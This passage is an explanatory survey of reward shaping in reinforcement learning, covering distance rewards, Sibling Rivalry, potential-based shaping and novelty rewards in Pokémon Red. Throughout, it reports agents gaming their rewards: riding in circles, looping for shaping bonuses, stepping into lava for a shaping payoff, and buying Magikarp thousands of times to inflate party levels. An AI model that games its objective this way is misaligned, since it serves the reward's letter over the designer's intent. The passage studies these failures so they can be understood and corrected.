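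Later, the agent stops at the near point in 95 percent of attempts, at the start in 4 percent and on the far stretch in 1 percent. The average score has risen to −2.11, so an attempt that ends on the far stretch now scores 2.89 below average. The agent therefore goes there less often than before and is discouraged more strongly each time it does. A learning agent wanders less as its score improves, whereas the random walker in the calculation for the grid with the wall kept wandering at the same rate and would eventually have got round.

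### Two attempts from the same start

Trott and colleagues first fixed the track by hand. They added a bonus for stopping far from a chosen point, the anti-goal ḡ:

r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)] otherwise.

With the anti-goal at the local optimum, the agent soon learned to reach the goal. But the designer must know where the agent will get stuck, and a fixed anti-goal may create a new local optimum elsewhere.

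Their method, Sibling Rivalry, finds anti-goals from the agent's own behaviour. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and goal, and each attempt uses the other's end point as its anti-goal. Training on distance makes the attempt that ends closer to the goal more likely and the farther one less likely, so the closer attempt's end point is used to estimate where the policy is heading. If that is a local optimum, the farther attempt gets more reward for ending away from it.

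In the grid from the first section, the goal is at (4,0), behind a wall. Suppose one attempt ends at (1,0), against the wall and 3 squares from the goal. The table shows the reward the other attempt would earn for stopping at various squares on the way around the wall.

| Where the farther attempt stops | Distance to goal | Distance to (1,0) | Shaped reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
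| (1,1) | 3.16 | 1.00 | −3.16 | −2.16 |
| (1,2) | 3.61 | 2.00 | −3.61 | −1.61 |
| (1,3) | 4.24 | 3.00 | −4.24 | −1.24 |
| (1,4) | 5.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 | −1.00 |
| (2,4) | 4.47 | 4.12 | −4.47 | −0.35 |
| (3,4) | 4.12 | 4.47 | −4.12 | 0 |

The shaped reward falls for the first four squares, while the Sibling Rivalry reward rises all the way. An attempt that only backs away from the wall gains nothing, since it earns −3 at (0,0), (−1,0) and (−2,0). The farther attempt is therefore rewarded for moving sideways round the obstacle, not just for staying far from the other attempt.

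The attempt that stopped at the wall also gets a new score. If the other attempt ended at (1,3), the one at the wall earns min[0, −3 + 3] = 0, the most an unsuccessful attempt can earn. Learning from it would reinforce stopping at the wall. The method therefore always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal, but learns from the closer one only if it reaches the goal or the two end within a set distance ε of each other. When the two end close together, including both lets the agent use the distance signal to move towards the goal. Once the policy reliably reaches the goal, every attempt earns 1, as under the sparse reward.

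On the circular track, the closer attempts at first ended near the local optimum and later at the goal.

### Learning from the goals an agent happens to reach

Trott and colleagues also compared Sibling Rivalry with methods that use only the sparse reward. One was a curiosity reward, which the agent gets for events it predicts badly. Another was the method introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017).

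Hindsight replay makes use of failed attempts. Suppose an agent aims for one place and ends up in another. The algorithm stores the attempt with its original goal, and then again as if the place it reached had been the goal. Changing the recorded goal doesn't change the moves or their effects, so the second record is a true example of how to reach that place. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, or that the agent chose while pursuing a different goal.

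Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits that the agent must turn into a random target string by flipping one bit at a time. The agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until the strings match. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the task only up to 13 bits, but up to 50 with hindsight replay. With hindsight replay, a simulated robot arm also learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target almost perfectly, using only sparse rewards. The same learning algorithm failed at all three tasks without hindsight replay.

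Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from its target. Neither version of the algorithm solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. They suggest that a distance reward penalises an agent for pushing the box the wrong way, which it will often do before it can control the box. They also point out that such a reward differs from the criterion for success, which is whether the object ends close enough to the target.

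### Results in four settings

Trott and colleagues ran their first two tests in mazes. The point maze measures 10 by 10 units, with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent has 50 steps to reach the goal. It sees its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. In the ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other. A high-level policy chooses a nearby subgoal every 20 steps, and a low-level policy moves the legs to reach it.

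The distance-trained agent and Sibling Rivalry both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from the policy's latest attempts. Each method had five runs per maze.

| Method | Point maze, runs that found the goal | Ant maze, runs that found the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
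| Hindsight experience replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low success rates |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the point maze, the distance-trained agent consistently went to a corridor at the top and stayed there. In the ant maze, the wall stopped it. The low-level policy that moved the ant's legs was also trained on distance, but to a subgoal only 20 steps away. This worked well enough for Sibling Rivalry to solve the maze. A wall is less likely to make the straight-line distance misleading over such short stretches.

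Five runs are few, but 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 in both mazes is a clear difference. The comparison with hindsight replay is less fair because Trott and colleagues placed every goal at the far end of the ant maze, whereas earlier versions spread goals throughout it. They acknowledge that a wider spread makes learning considerably easier, because the agent can start with nearby goals and work outwards. Hindsight replay can teach an agent to reach places it has visited, but in these mazes the agent rarely learned to reach the far end.

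In the third test, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and switches pixels to reproduce a given picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The grid has no walls, and the agent never has to increase the distance to finish, since every correct switch lowers it by one. Yet PPO with the distance reward made no progress. Early in training the agent switches pixels almost at random, which usually adds errors, so it learns to stop switching. Sibling Rivalry avoided this, and hindsight replay learned the task quickly. The curiosity reward failed. DQN gradually learned the task from the distance reward, but only when it received the reward at every step.

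Unlike the agent stuck at the wall, this agent never has to move away from its goal to reach it. A policy that switched only the right pixels would improve its score from the first switch. But the agent can't yet tell which pixels are right, and switching slightly more often at random lowers its score. It is therefore stuck at a local optimum in the space of policies, even though the distance has no local minimum away from the goal. A better map would help the agent at the wall, but it would not help here.

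The bit-string task supports this explanation, because Andrychowicz and colleagues report that a distance-based reward solves it. The start and target are both random, so about half the bits start out wrong. A random flip then helps about as often as it hurts, so an agent that flips bits at random has no reason to learn to stop.

The last test was in the block-building video game Minecraft. The agent had to copy a structure of up to 34 blocks from a first-person view. With the plain distance reward, it stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it built accurately and often matched the target exactly. Trott and colleagues did not test the other methods here, so this result shows that Sibling Rivalry works on a larger task but not how it compares with them.

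### The reviewers' objections

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Trott and colleagues, one reviewer asked how the agent could get down a long, straight corridor if the method keeps pushing it away from the attempt that got furthest. The reviewer argued that if the distance reward was strong enough to overcome this push, the method should fail in a U-shaped corridor, where distance to the goal is misleading.

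Trott and colleagues ran both tests. Sibling Rivalry solved the straight corridor at every length from 5 to 25 units and U-shaped corridors with sides of up to 15 units. In the longest U-shaped corridor, the local optimum was about 1.5 units from the goal, and the agent had to move roughly ten times that distance away before it could get closer. The method needed careful tuning there and gave good results only with ε between about 0.2 and 0.8. Curiosity and hindsight replay failed in the longest version of each corridor.

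The need to tune ε is a weakness. In the point maze, when ε was too low, the method discarded too many of the closer attempts and the agent explored without making much progress. When ε was too high, the agent settled in the top corridor, as it did with the plain distance reward. The best setting was about half the width of the point maze, but in the two tasks with discrete distances, keeping every attempt worked best. A designer who doesn't know how misleading the distance is may have to try several values.

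The same reviewer suspected that the distance reward was a weak baseline because its global optimum might not be at the goal. This can happen if the agent receives the reward at every step. Suppose the agent stands 1.5 units from the goal behind a wall, and to reach the goal it has to walk 15 units away and back, one unit per step. Standing still for 50 steps gives a total reward of −75, while the walk gives a total below −200. Trott and colleagues replied that their baseline received the reward only at the end, where stopping at the wall gives −1.5 and reaching the goal gives 1. That answers the objection for the maze experiments, although many designers give distance rewards at every step.

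The reviewer also wanted a comparison with an agent rewarded for the number of map regions it visits in an episode. This reward helped the agent find the goal, and when the agent succeeded, it learned slightly faster than one trained with Sibling Rivalry. But it solved the two mazes less consistently, since an agent can visit many regions without reaching the goal.

Another reviewer pointed out that the new reward is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and asked how bad a distance measure could be before the method failed. The results in the U-shaped corridors partly answer that question. Trott and colleagues added that local optima can hinder learning even when the distance function is good, citing the pixel and Minecraft tasks. Two of the three reviewers also objected that the method needs two attempts from the same start. In a later test, Sibling Rivalry worked at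 least as well when the two starts were drawn separately from the same small area. That result does not cover environments that generate a new map for every episode, where the end point of one attempt may be meaningless on the other's map.

### Later work on the same mazes

*Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that solves both mazes faster. At first the agent ignores the distant goal. It returns to places it has reached but seldom visited and explores around them, which gradually extends the area it can reach. As this area comes to include the real goals, the agent switches to pursuing them. Hindsight replay, which pursued the real goals from the start, failed again.

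Sibling Rivalry needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90 percent success in the point maze and 25 million in the ant maze. The new method was almost 100 times faster in the point maze and roughly 10 times faster in the ant maze. Part of this gap probably comes from the new method's learning algorithm, which reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns only from recent attempts. In a better-controlled comparison that used the same learning algorithm with other rules for choosing practice goals, none of those rules solved the point maze within a million steps. Pitis and colleagues conclude that straight-line distance should not guide exploration. But their method shares a weakness with novelty search in open mazes. In a block-stacking task, the version that never switches to the real goals eventually began to pursue places off the edge of the table.

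Later experiments found the same bias in agents that weren't rewarded for distance. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network called the critic turns situations and goals into points in an abstract space. Training puts each situation close to the goals that the agent later reached from it, and the policy chooses actions that the critic places near the current goal. In a U-shaped maze where the ant must first move away from its goal, a critic with 4 layers gave high values to places near the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while the values from a critic with 64 layers followed the corridor.

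Larger networks still need data that covers enough of the environment. Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on the same data, and the deep ones did much better when a deep network had collected it. When a shallow network had collected the data, both did poorly because it covered too little.

Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, changed the abstract space instead. Hyperbolic space is nearly flat over short distances but resembles a branching tree over long ones, where the way from one branch to another leads back through the fork. Long routes in a maze have a similar structure. They tested the critics on pairs of goals at similar straight-line distances whose routes differed in length by at least 10 units. Hyperbolic critics identified the longer route more often than ordinary ones. When a wall blocked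 the direct way, ordinary critics, unlike hyperbolic ones, tended to point the agent at it.

In a U-shaped maze with a simulated humanoid, an ordinary agent ran at the wall, vaulted over it and fell in the goal area, while a hyperbolic agent walked round the corner and stood at the goal. A 64-layer hyperbolic agent spent about 240 steps at the goal, compared with about 100 for the 1,024-layer ordinary agent that Wang and colleagues had trained. The advantage disappeared when Klein and colleagues made the space almost flat, which supports their explanation. In an open arena, where the humanoid could go straight to the goal, the curved space made it perform worse. Both kinds of agent still had difficulty with goals behind the maze's inner wall.

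## Potential-based shaping: what its guarantee covers and what it leaves open

Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward once, at the end of an attempt. Many designers reward the agent at every step for getting closer, which can fail in another way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

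If the goal is outside such a circle, the bicycle gets closer to it during half of every lap, so the agent could keep collecting reward without reaching it, like the grid agent that paced between (0,0) and (1,0).

Klassen reduces the problem to a few places in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each trip forward and back adds 1 to the total. With no discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the round trip totals −2, the same as it would without either adjustment.

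### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), usually a higher number for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the task's own:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the agent makes three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. With discounting, the three extra rewards add up to

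[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Such a sum telescopes, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, whatever route the agent took.

A terminal state is one that ends the episode, such as the goal. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every terminal state, the extra reward over an episode that ends there totals exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state s₀, so this total is the same for every policy that finishes. If an episode never ends, the factor γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀). The extra reward therefore does not change which policy is best.

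Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the original reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards around a loop add up to zero because the agent returns to the same potential. With discounting, individual steps of a loop can still give a positive extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can gain by looping. For example, in the grid with the open-ended wall, let Φ be minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and let γ be 0.9. The step from (0,0) to (1,0) gives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the step back gives 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. With discounting, the loop's extra rewards add up to 1.3 − 0.54 = 0.76. But the loop also delays everything that follows by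 two steps, which reduces the value of the extra reward still to come from (0,0) from 4 to 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The total is 0.76 + 3.24 = 4, the same as without the loop.

Some designers want a reward that changes the best policy. Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without touching two pillars that it could not sense, as described in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. If the reward penalizes only collisions and steps, the highest-reward path skims the pillar, and the arm hits it when the pillar is thicker than in training. Hao added a penalty for being near a pillar and deliberately did not make it potential-based. A potential-based penalty would have left the skimming path optimal. With the added penalty, the smallest gap between arm and pillar grew from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres, while the path became about 19 percent longer.

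### The wall and the key

The table applies the formula with γ = 1 to the wall and to the room with the locked door. It compares two potentials, minus the straight-line distance and minus the number of moves remaining. In the locked room, the count of remaining moves takes account of whether the agent has the key. (The calculations are the author's own.)

| Stretch of the route | Straight-line distance | Extra reward | Moves remaining | Extra reward |
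| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall: (0,0) to (1,0) | 4 to 3 | +1 | 12 to 11 | +1 |
| Wall: (1,0) to (1,4) | 3 to 5 | −2 | 11 to 7 | +4 |
| Wall: (1,4) to the goal | 5 to 0 | +5 | 7 to 0 | +7 |
| Key: start to the key | 4 to 7 | −3 | 10 to 7 | +3 |
| Key: back to the start | 7 to 4 | +3 | 7 to 4 | +3 |
| Key: start to the goal | 4 to 0 | +4 | 4 to 0 | +4 |

With the straight-line potential, an agent going round the wall first loses 2 and then gains 5. An agent that waits at (1,0) until time runs out earns 1 in total, while one that goes round earns 4 plus the reward for the goal. Going round is correctly ranked above waiting, but the agent still has to take the loss before it reaches the gain. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the wall, as it did under the plain distance reward.

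The agent loses 3 in shaping reward on the way to the key and gains 3 on the way back. It would receive the same rewards on this walk if there were no key at (−3,0), so the shaping reward doesn't indicate that the key is worth fetching. The agent benefits from the key only later, when it gets through the door.

Shaping based on the number of remaining moves gives the agent a reward of 1 for each move that reduces that number, even on the way out to the key, and a reward of −1 for moving right before it has the key. The theorem allows this because a potential may depend on anything in the state, including whether the agent has the key.

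Ng and colleagues used the same idea in a grid where the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before it goes to the goal. As Klassen describes it, the state records which flags the agent has, and one of their potentials is

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t,

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has achieved and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. Between flags the potential stays the same, so the agent has to find each one by exploring. This asks less of the designer than counting every remaining move, but the designer still has to know that the flags matter and in what order.

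### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't limit how long an agent takes to find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, in the extreme by steering exploration away from the productive parts of the environment.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) worked out exactly what the potential does for learners that keep a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the future reward for taking a certain action in a certain state. Q-learning is the best-known of these methods. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

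Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of Q₀ for state s. If both go through the same experiences, they change their tables by the same amount at every step, because the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update and the initial values add the same amount to the second's. Their entries for state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, including ε-greedy, chooses the same way for both.

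For these learners, shaping is equivalent to a first guess at the value of each state. Wiewiora cites earlier work on agents that must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the first guesses are too low, the time an agent needs to reach the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because whenever a result falls short of the guess, the agent goes somewhere it has not yet tried.

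The straight-line potential can be too high or too low, depending on the task's own reward. Suppose first that every move on the grid gives a reward of −1, so that a square's true value is minus the number of moves remaining. The potential, which is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, is never below this value. At (1,0), all four actions start with an estimate of −3. When the agent tries to move right, it hits the wall, receives −1 and stays at (1,0), so with a learning rate of 1 its estimate for moving right falls to −4. The other three directions now look better, so it tries one of them. Its estimates in the dead end keep falling until it leaves.

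Now suppose moves carry no penalty and only the goal gives a reward. The initial estimates are then too low. Bumping into the wall leaves the estimate for that action at −3, while a first try at moving up lowers the estimate for moving up to −3.16, so the agent leaves (1,0) only by random moves. (Both examples are again the author's own.) So a misleading potential need not stall an agent, and a small penalty per move can be enough to free it, at least when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state.

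Most agents in this field use neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming without qualification that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for these agents. The effect of a potential on them has to be tested by experiment.

### A test with lava

Early experiments with potential-based shaping used grids without walls, where straight-line and shortest-path distances do not differ in this way. Later comparisons had walls but mostly used other forms of reward, so when an agent stalled in front of a wall, it was hard to tell whether the distance measure or the form of the reward was the cause. In the preprint *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) put both distances into the exact potential-based form and changed nothing else.

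The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Each map is 9 by 9 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening separates them. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The agent has 324 steps to reach the goal and earns a reward of up to 1, with more for arriving sooner. It has no memory and sees only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. Every episode has a new map. The training program computes the potentials from the full map and scales them so that Φ is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal.

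All agents learned with PPO for 3 million steps, with γ = 0.99. There were 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their conditions, measures and tests before the experiments, although they decided on the last ten runs after seeing earlier results.

| Task and view | Reward | Average success over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
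| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | Sparse only | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | Sparse only | 0.44 | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |
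| Wall, 7 by 7 | Sparse only | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | Sparse only | 0.94 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 3 of 10 | – |

On LavaCrossing, agents trained with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents trained with either of the other two rewards, with both views. Learning speed did not differ detectably between the straight-line potential and the sparse reward. After correction for the number of tests, the advantage of the shortest-path potential over the sparse reward is borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007).

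The agents' behaviour fits the explanation that the shortest-path potential helped them find the opening. With the larger view, agents trained on the sparse reward seldom died after about the first 100,000 steps. They mostly ran out of time, and in 88 percent of those episodes they had not crossed the lava line. At the end of training, agents with the straight-line potential still ran out of time without crossing in 23.1 percent of episodes, compared with 6.1 percent for agents with the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, the sparse reward alone was enough, so neither potential could improve on it much.

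Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus like the one in the bicycle experiment, which rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalize increases. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and after training they moved in loops in nearly every test episode. An agent can step forward, turn around, step back and turn around again in six actions. Repeating this loop indefinitely yields about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while completing the task yields at most 1.

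Such a bonus does not always spoil a reward. Hao's robot arm also received one, which Hao justified by saying that it lets the arm take detours. But the arm's reward also penalized the remaining distance at every step, which discouraged lingering.

### Deaths and loops under the correct formula

The early deaths in lava follow from the rule that terminal states must have a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. Without it, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) would depend on where the episode ended, and shaping could change which policy is best. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, like the goal's.

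Suppose an agent is halfway to the goal, with Φ = −0.5, and next to the lava. If it steps in, it receives a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12 under the straight-line potential. Over the whole episode, an agent that dies and an agent that reaches the goal collect the same discounted shaping reward, 1 in total, but only the one that reaches the goal also gets the task reward. Lava is therefore never the best choice, but an agent that has not yet found the goal has no task reward from which to learn this.

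The rule applies to both potentials, and both raised the death rate. The straight-line potential raised it more. With either view, it more than doubled the rate seen under the sparse reward. A likely reason is that it draws the agent straight towards the lava, whereas the shortest-path potential draws it towards the opening. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the death rates as exploratory because their registered tests were about learning speed.

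They also tried to keep agents away from the lava by lowering the potential of the cells beside it by about 0.12. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3 percent of early episodes ended in lava. The change may have failed because it raised the reward for entering the lava. If a cell's potential drops from −0.5 to about −0.62, the formula gives an agent 0.62 instead of 0.5 for stepping from that cell into the lava. The opening is also next to the lava, so the change made the only way across less attractive.

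With the shortest-path potential, three of the ten runs on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view never learned to reach the goal, whereas all ten runs with the sparse reward did. In those three runs, almost every training episode lasted until time ran out, and the trained agents went round in loops.

Discounting is a possible explanation. When Φ is negative and γ is 0.99, an agent that turns on the spot or bumps into a wall receives a small positive reward of 0.99Φ − Φ, or −0.01Φ. If it stays as far from the goal as it started, this adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps before discounting. This advantage cancels out when later rewards are discounted, as the theorem assumes, but PPO learns from shorter stretches of an episode and, in this setup, from rescaled rewards. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 collected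 by episodes that reached the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned. The cause is unknown, but it may be that the agent has to estimate values that depend on its position on the whole map while seeing only a 5-by-5 window.

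These experiments show that a potential can satisfy the theorem and still make learning slower or more dangerous. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, even the straight-line potential did significantly worse than no shaping. The experiments covered only two small grids and one set of PPO settings, so they give limited guidance on choosing a potential for other tasks.

### Shortest paths without a map

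Computing shortest-path distance requires a map, which an exploring agent does not have, but often only the training program needs one. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) rewards a navigating agent for each reduction in shortest-path distance to the goal and adds 2.5 for reaching it. Computing this reward requires the true map during training, but the trained agent needs neither the reward nor the map. When the experimenters removed the distance term, the agent failed completely.

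Drone experiments show how much the choice of distance can matter outside small grids. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained simulated quadrotors to fly around obstacles using a depth camera. One version of the reward was for reducing the straight-line distance to the target. Another used shortest-path distances, computed on a map with Dijkstra's algorithm. The researchers then tested the drones without a map in eight new environments, with 50 flights in each.

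| Target speed | Successful flights, straight-line reward | Successful flights, shortest-path reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

The shortest-path reward did better at every speed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way it steers drones out of traps such as U-shaped obstacles. The gap of about 10 percentage points at 3 metres per second is probably better evidence about stalling than the widest gap, at 9 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues link failures at the lower speed to drones that made too little progress, whereas more of the failures at the higher speed may have been crashes, because a fast drone has less time to avoid an obstacle.

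The reward was also not exactly potential-based, because it left out γ and capped the progress it counted per step. The result therefore supports using shortest-path distance as a guide but does not test the theorem.

A shortest-path reward does not always produce direct routes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Think before Go*, trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph. They observed that agents rewarded for shortest-path progress tended to move back and forth over short distances. The rewards for a step forward and a step back cancel out, leaving only the penalty of 0.01 per step. Li and colleagues added a penalty for distance travelled and for returning to places just visited.

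When no map is available, even for training, an agent can try to learn the distances. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the minimum number of actions between two states and uses the negative of that number as a potential, in the exact form of the theorem. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019), the learned distances in an S-shaped maze follow the walls closely, as a shortest-path reward requires.

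In that maze, however, training episodes began at random points throughout, so the agent had experience of every part. An agent that always starts on the near side of a wall and stalls there never experiences a route around it. Its estimate for the far side is then a guess, which may well resemble straight-line distance, as it did for the small critic networks that Wang and colleagues trained in a U-shaped maze.

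The estimates also depend on how the agent behaves. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measures the average time a policy takes to get from one state to another, and trains the distance network alongside the policy. If the policy wanders, two states can seem far apart even when a short route connects them. The distances should become more accurate as the policy improves, but the policy relies on them while it is still learning.

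A designer can limit the damage from poor estimates by weakening the shaping over the course of training. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) does this with a potential derived from a network that predicts reward, so the network's errors matter less as the task's own reward takes over. This helps an agent that has already begun to reach the goal. If the errors prevent the agent from ever reaching it, weakening the shaping leaves it with only the sparse reward.

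The potential can also come from a model that already has some general knowledge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model trained on images and text to judge how close a state is to the goal. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so the designer can keep improving it as the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a potential from a language model, but its pilot ran without the shaping to save computation. The paper leaves open whether that potential speeds up or slows down learning.

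## New screens and new squares in Pokémon Red

Without a map for computing distances, a designer can instead reward the agent for reaching something new. Novelty search scored each robot only after its run, but a learning agent usually earns its novelty reward during the attempt, each time it encounters a screen or place for the first time. Several groups have trained agents this way on Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy. A new player needs about 25 hours to finish the game and spends much of that time on preparation that visiting new places does not accomplish by itself.

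### What the game requires

The player moves a character across a grid, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses a party of up to six of them in turn-based battles against others. A Pokémon faints when it runs out of hit points. Those that win grow stronger by gaining levels. Attacks have types, and some types do extra damage to others, as water does to fire. If the whole party faints, the player blacks out and reappears at the last Pokémon Center they visited, which heals the party. A player who has never visited one reappears at home in Pallet Town.

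On the first errand, the player walks from Pallet Town to Viridian City, picks up a parcel and takes it back to a professor in Pallet Town before going on. An agent rewarded for new squares earns reward on the way out but none on the way back, as with the key in the first section. The player must later beat eight gym leaders. The first, Brock, is in Pewter City and uses rock Pokémon, which are weak against water attacks. The player then goes through Mt. Moon, a maze-like cave that leads to Cerulean City and the second leader, Misty.

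A tree blocks the way to the third gym, in Vermilion City, and only a Pokémon that knows the move Cut can remove it. *The Environment*, a page by a group around the independent researcher David Rubinstein, lists the steps needed to remove it. The player gets a ship's ticket from a character called Bill, beats a thief in Cerulean City and a rival on the ship, and gets an item from the captain that teaches Cut. The player then teaches Cut to a Pokémon that can learn it and uses the move in front of the tree.

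Pressing buttons at random makes almost no progress. In the online discussion *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025), where the group presented its work, a reply apparently from one of its members said that random play had not even left Pallet Town after billions of steps.

### Rewarding new screens

Peter Whidden, another independent researcher, drew wide attention to the game with his video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar+'s *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, he ran 40 games at a time, each covering two hours of play in about six minutes. The agent earned a point whenever the pixels on the screen differed noticeably from those it had seen before.

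This reward took the agent through Viridian Forest to Pewter City, but it also led the agent to stand and watch animated water. A short animation has few frames, so the reward for watching it should soon run out. It probably lasted longer because the water combined with other small changes on the screen. The agent also ran from every battle, because fighting delayed it from reaching new places and winning gave no reward.

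Whidden then added a reward based on the total level of the party. The agent began to fight and to catch Pokémon, but it also stored several of them using a computer at a Pokémon Center. Their levels no longer counted, so the agent lost a large amount of reward at once. It then avoided Pokémon Centers and never healed its party until Whidden changed the reward again. The agent also bought Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon, more than 10,000 times, because each purchase added five levels to the party in one step.

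The agent learned to beat Brock by luck, in an attempt where its Squirtle, a water Pokémon, had used up every move except a water attack. The agent later got deep into Mt. Moon but never found the way out, even after a total of 50,000 hours of game time.

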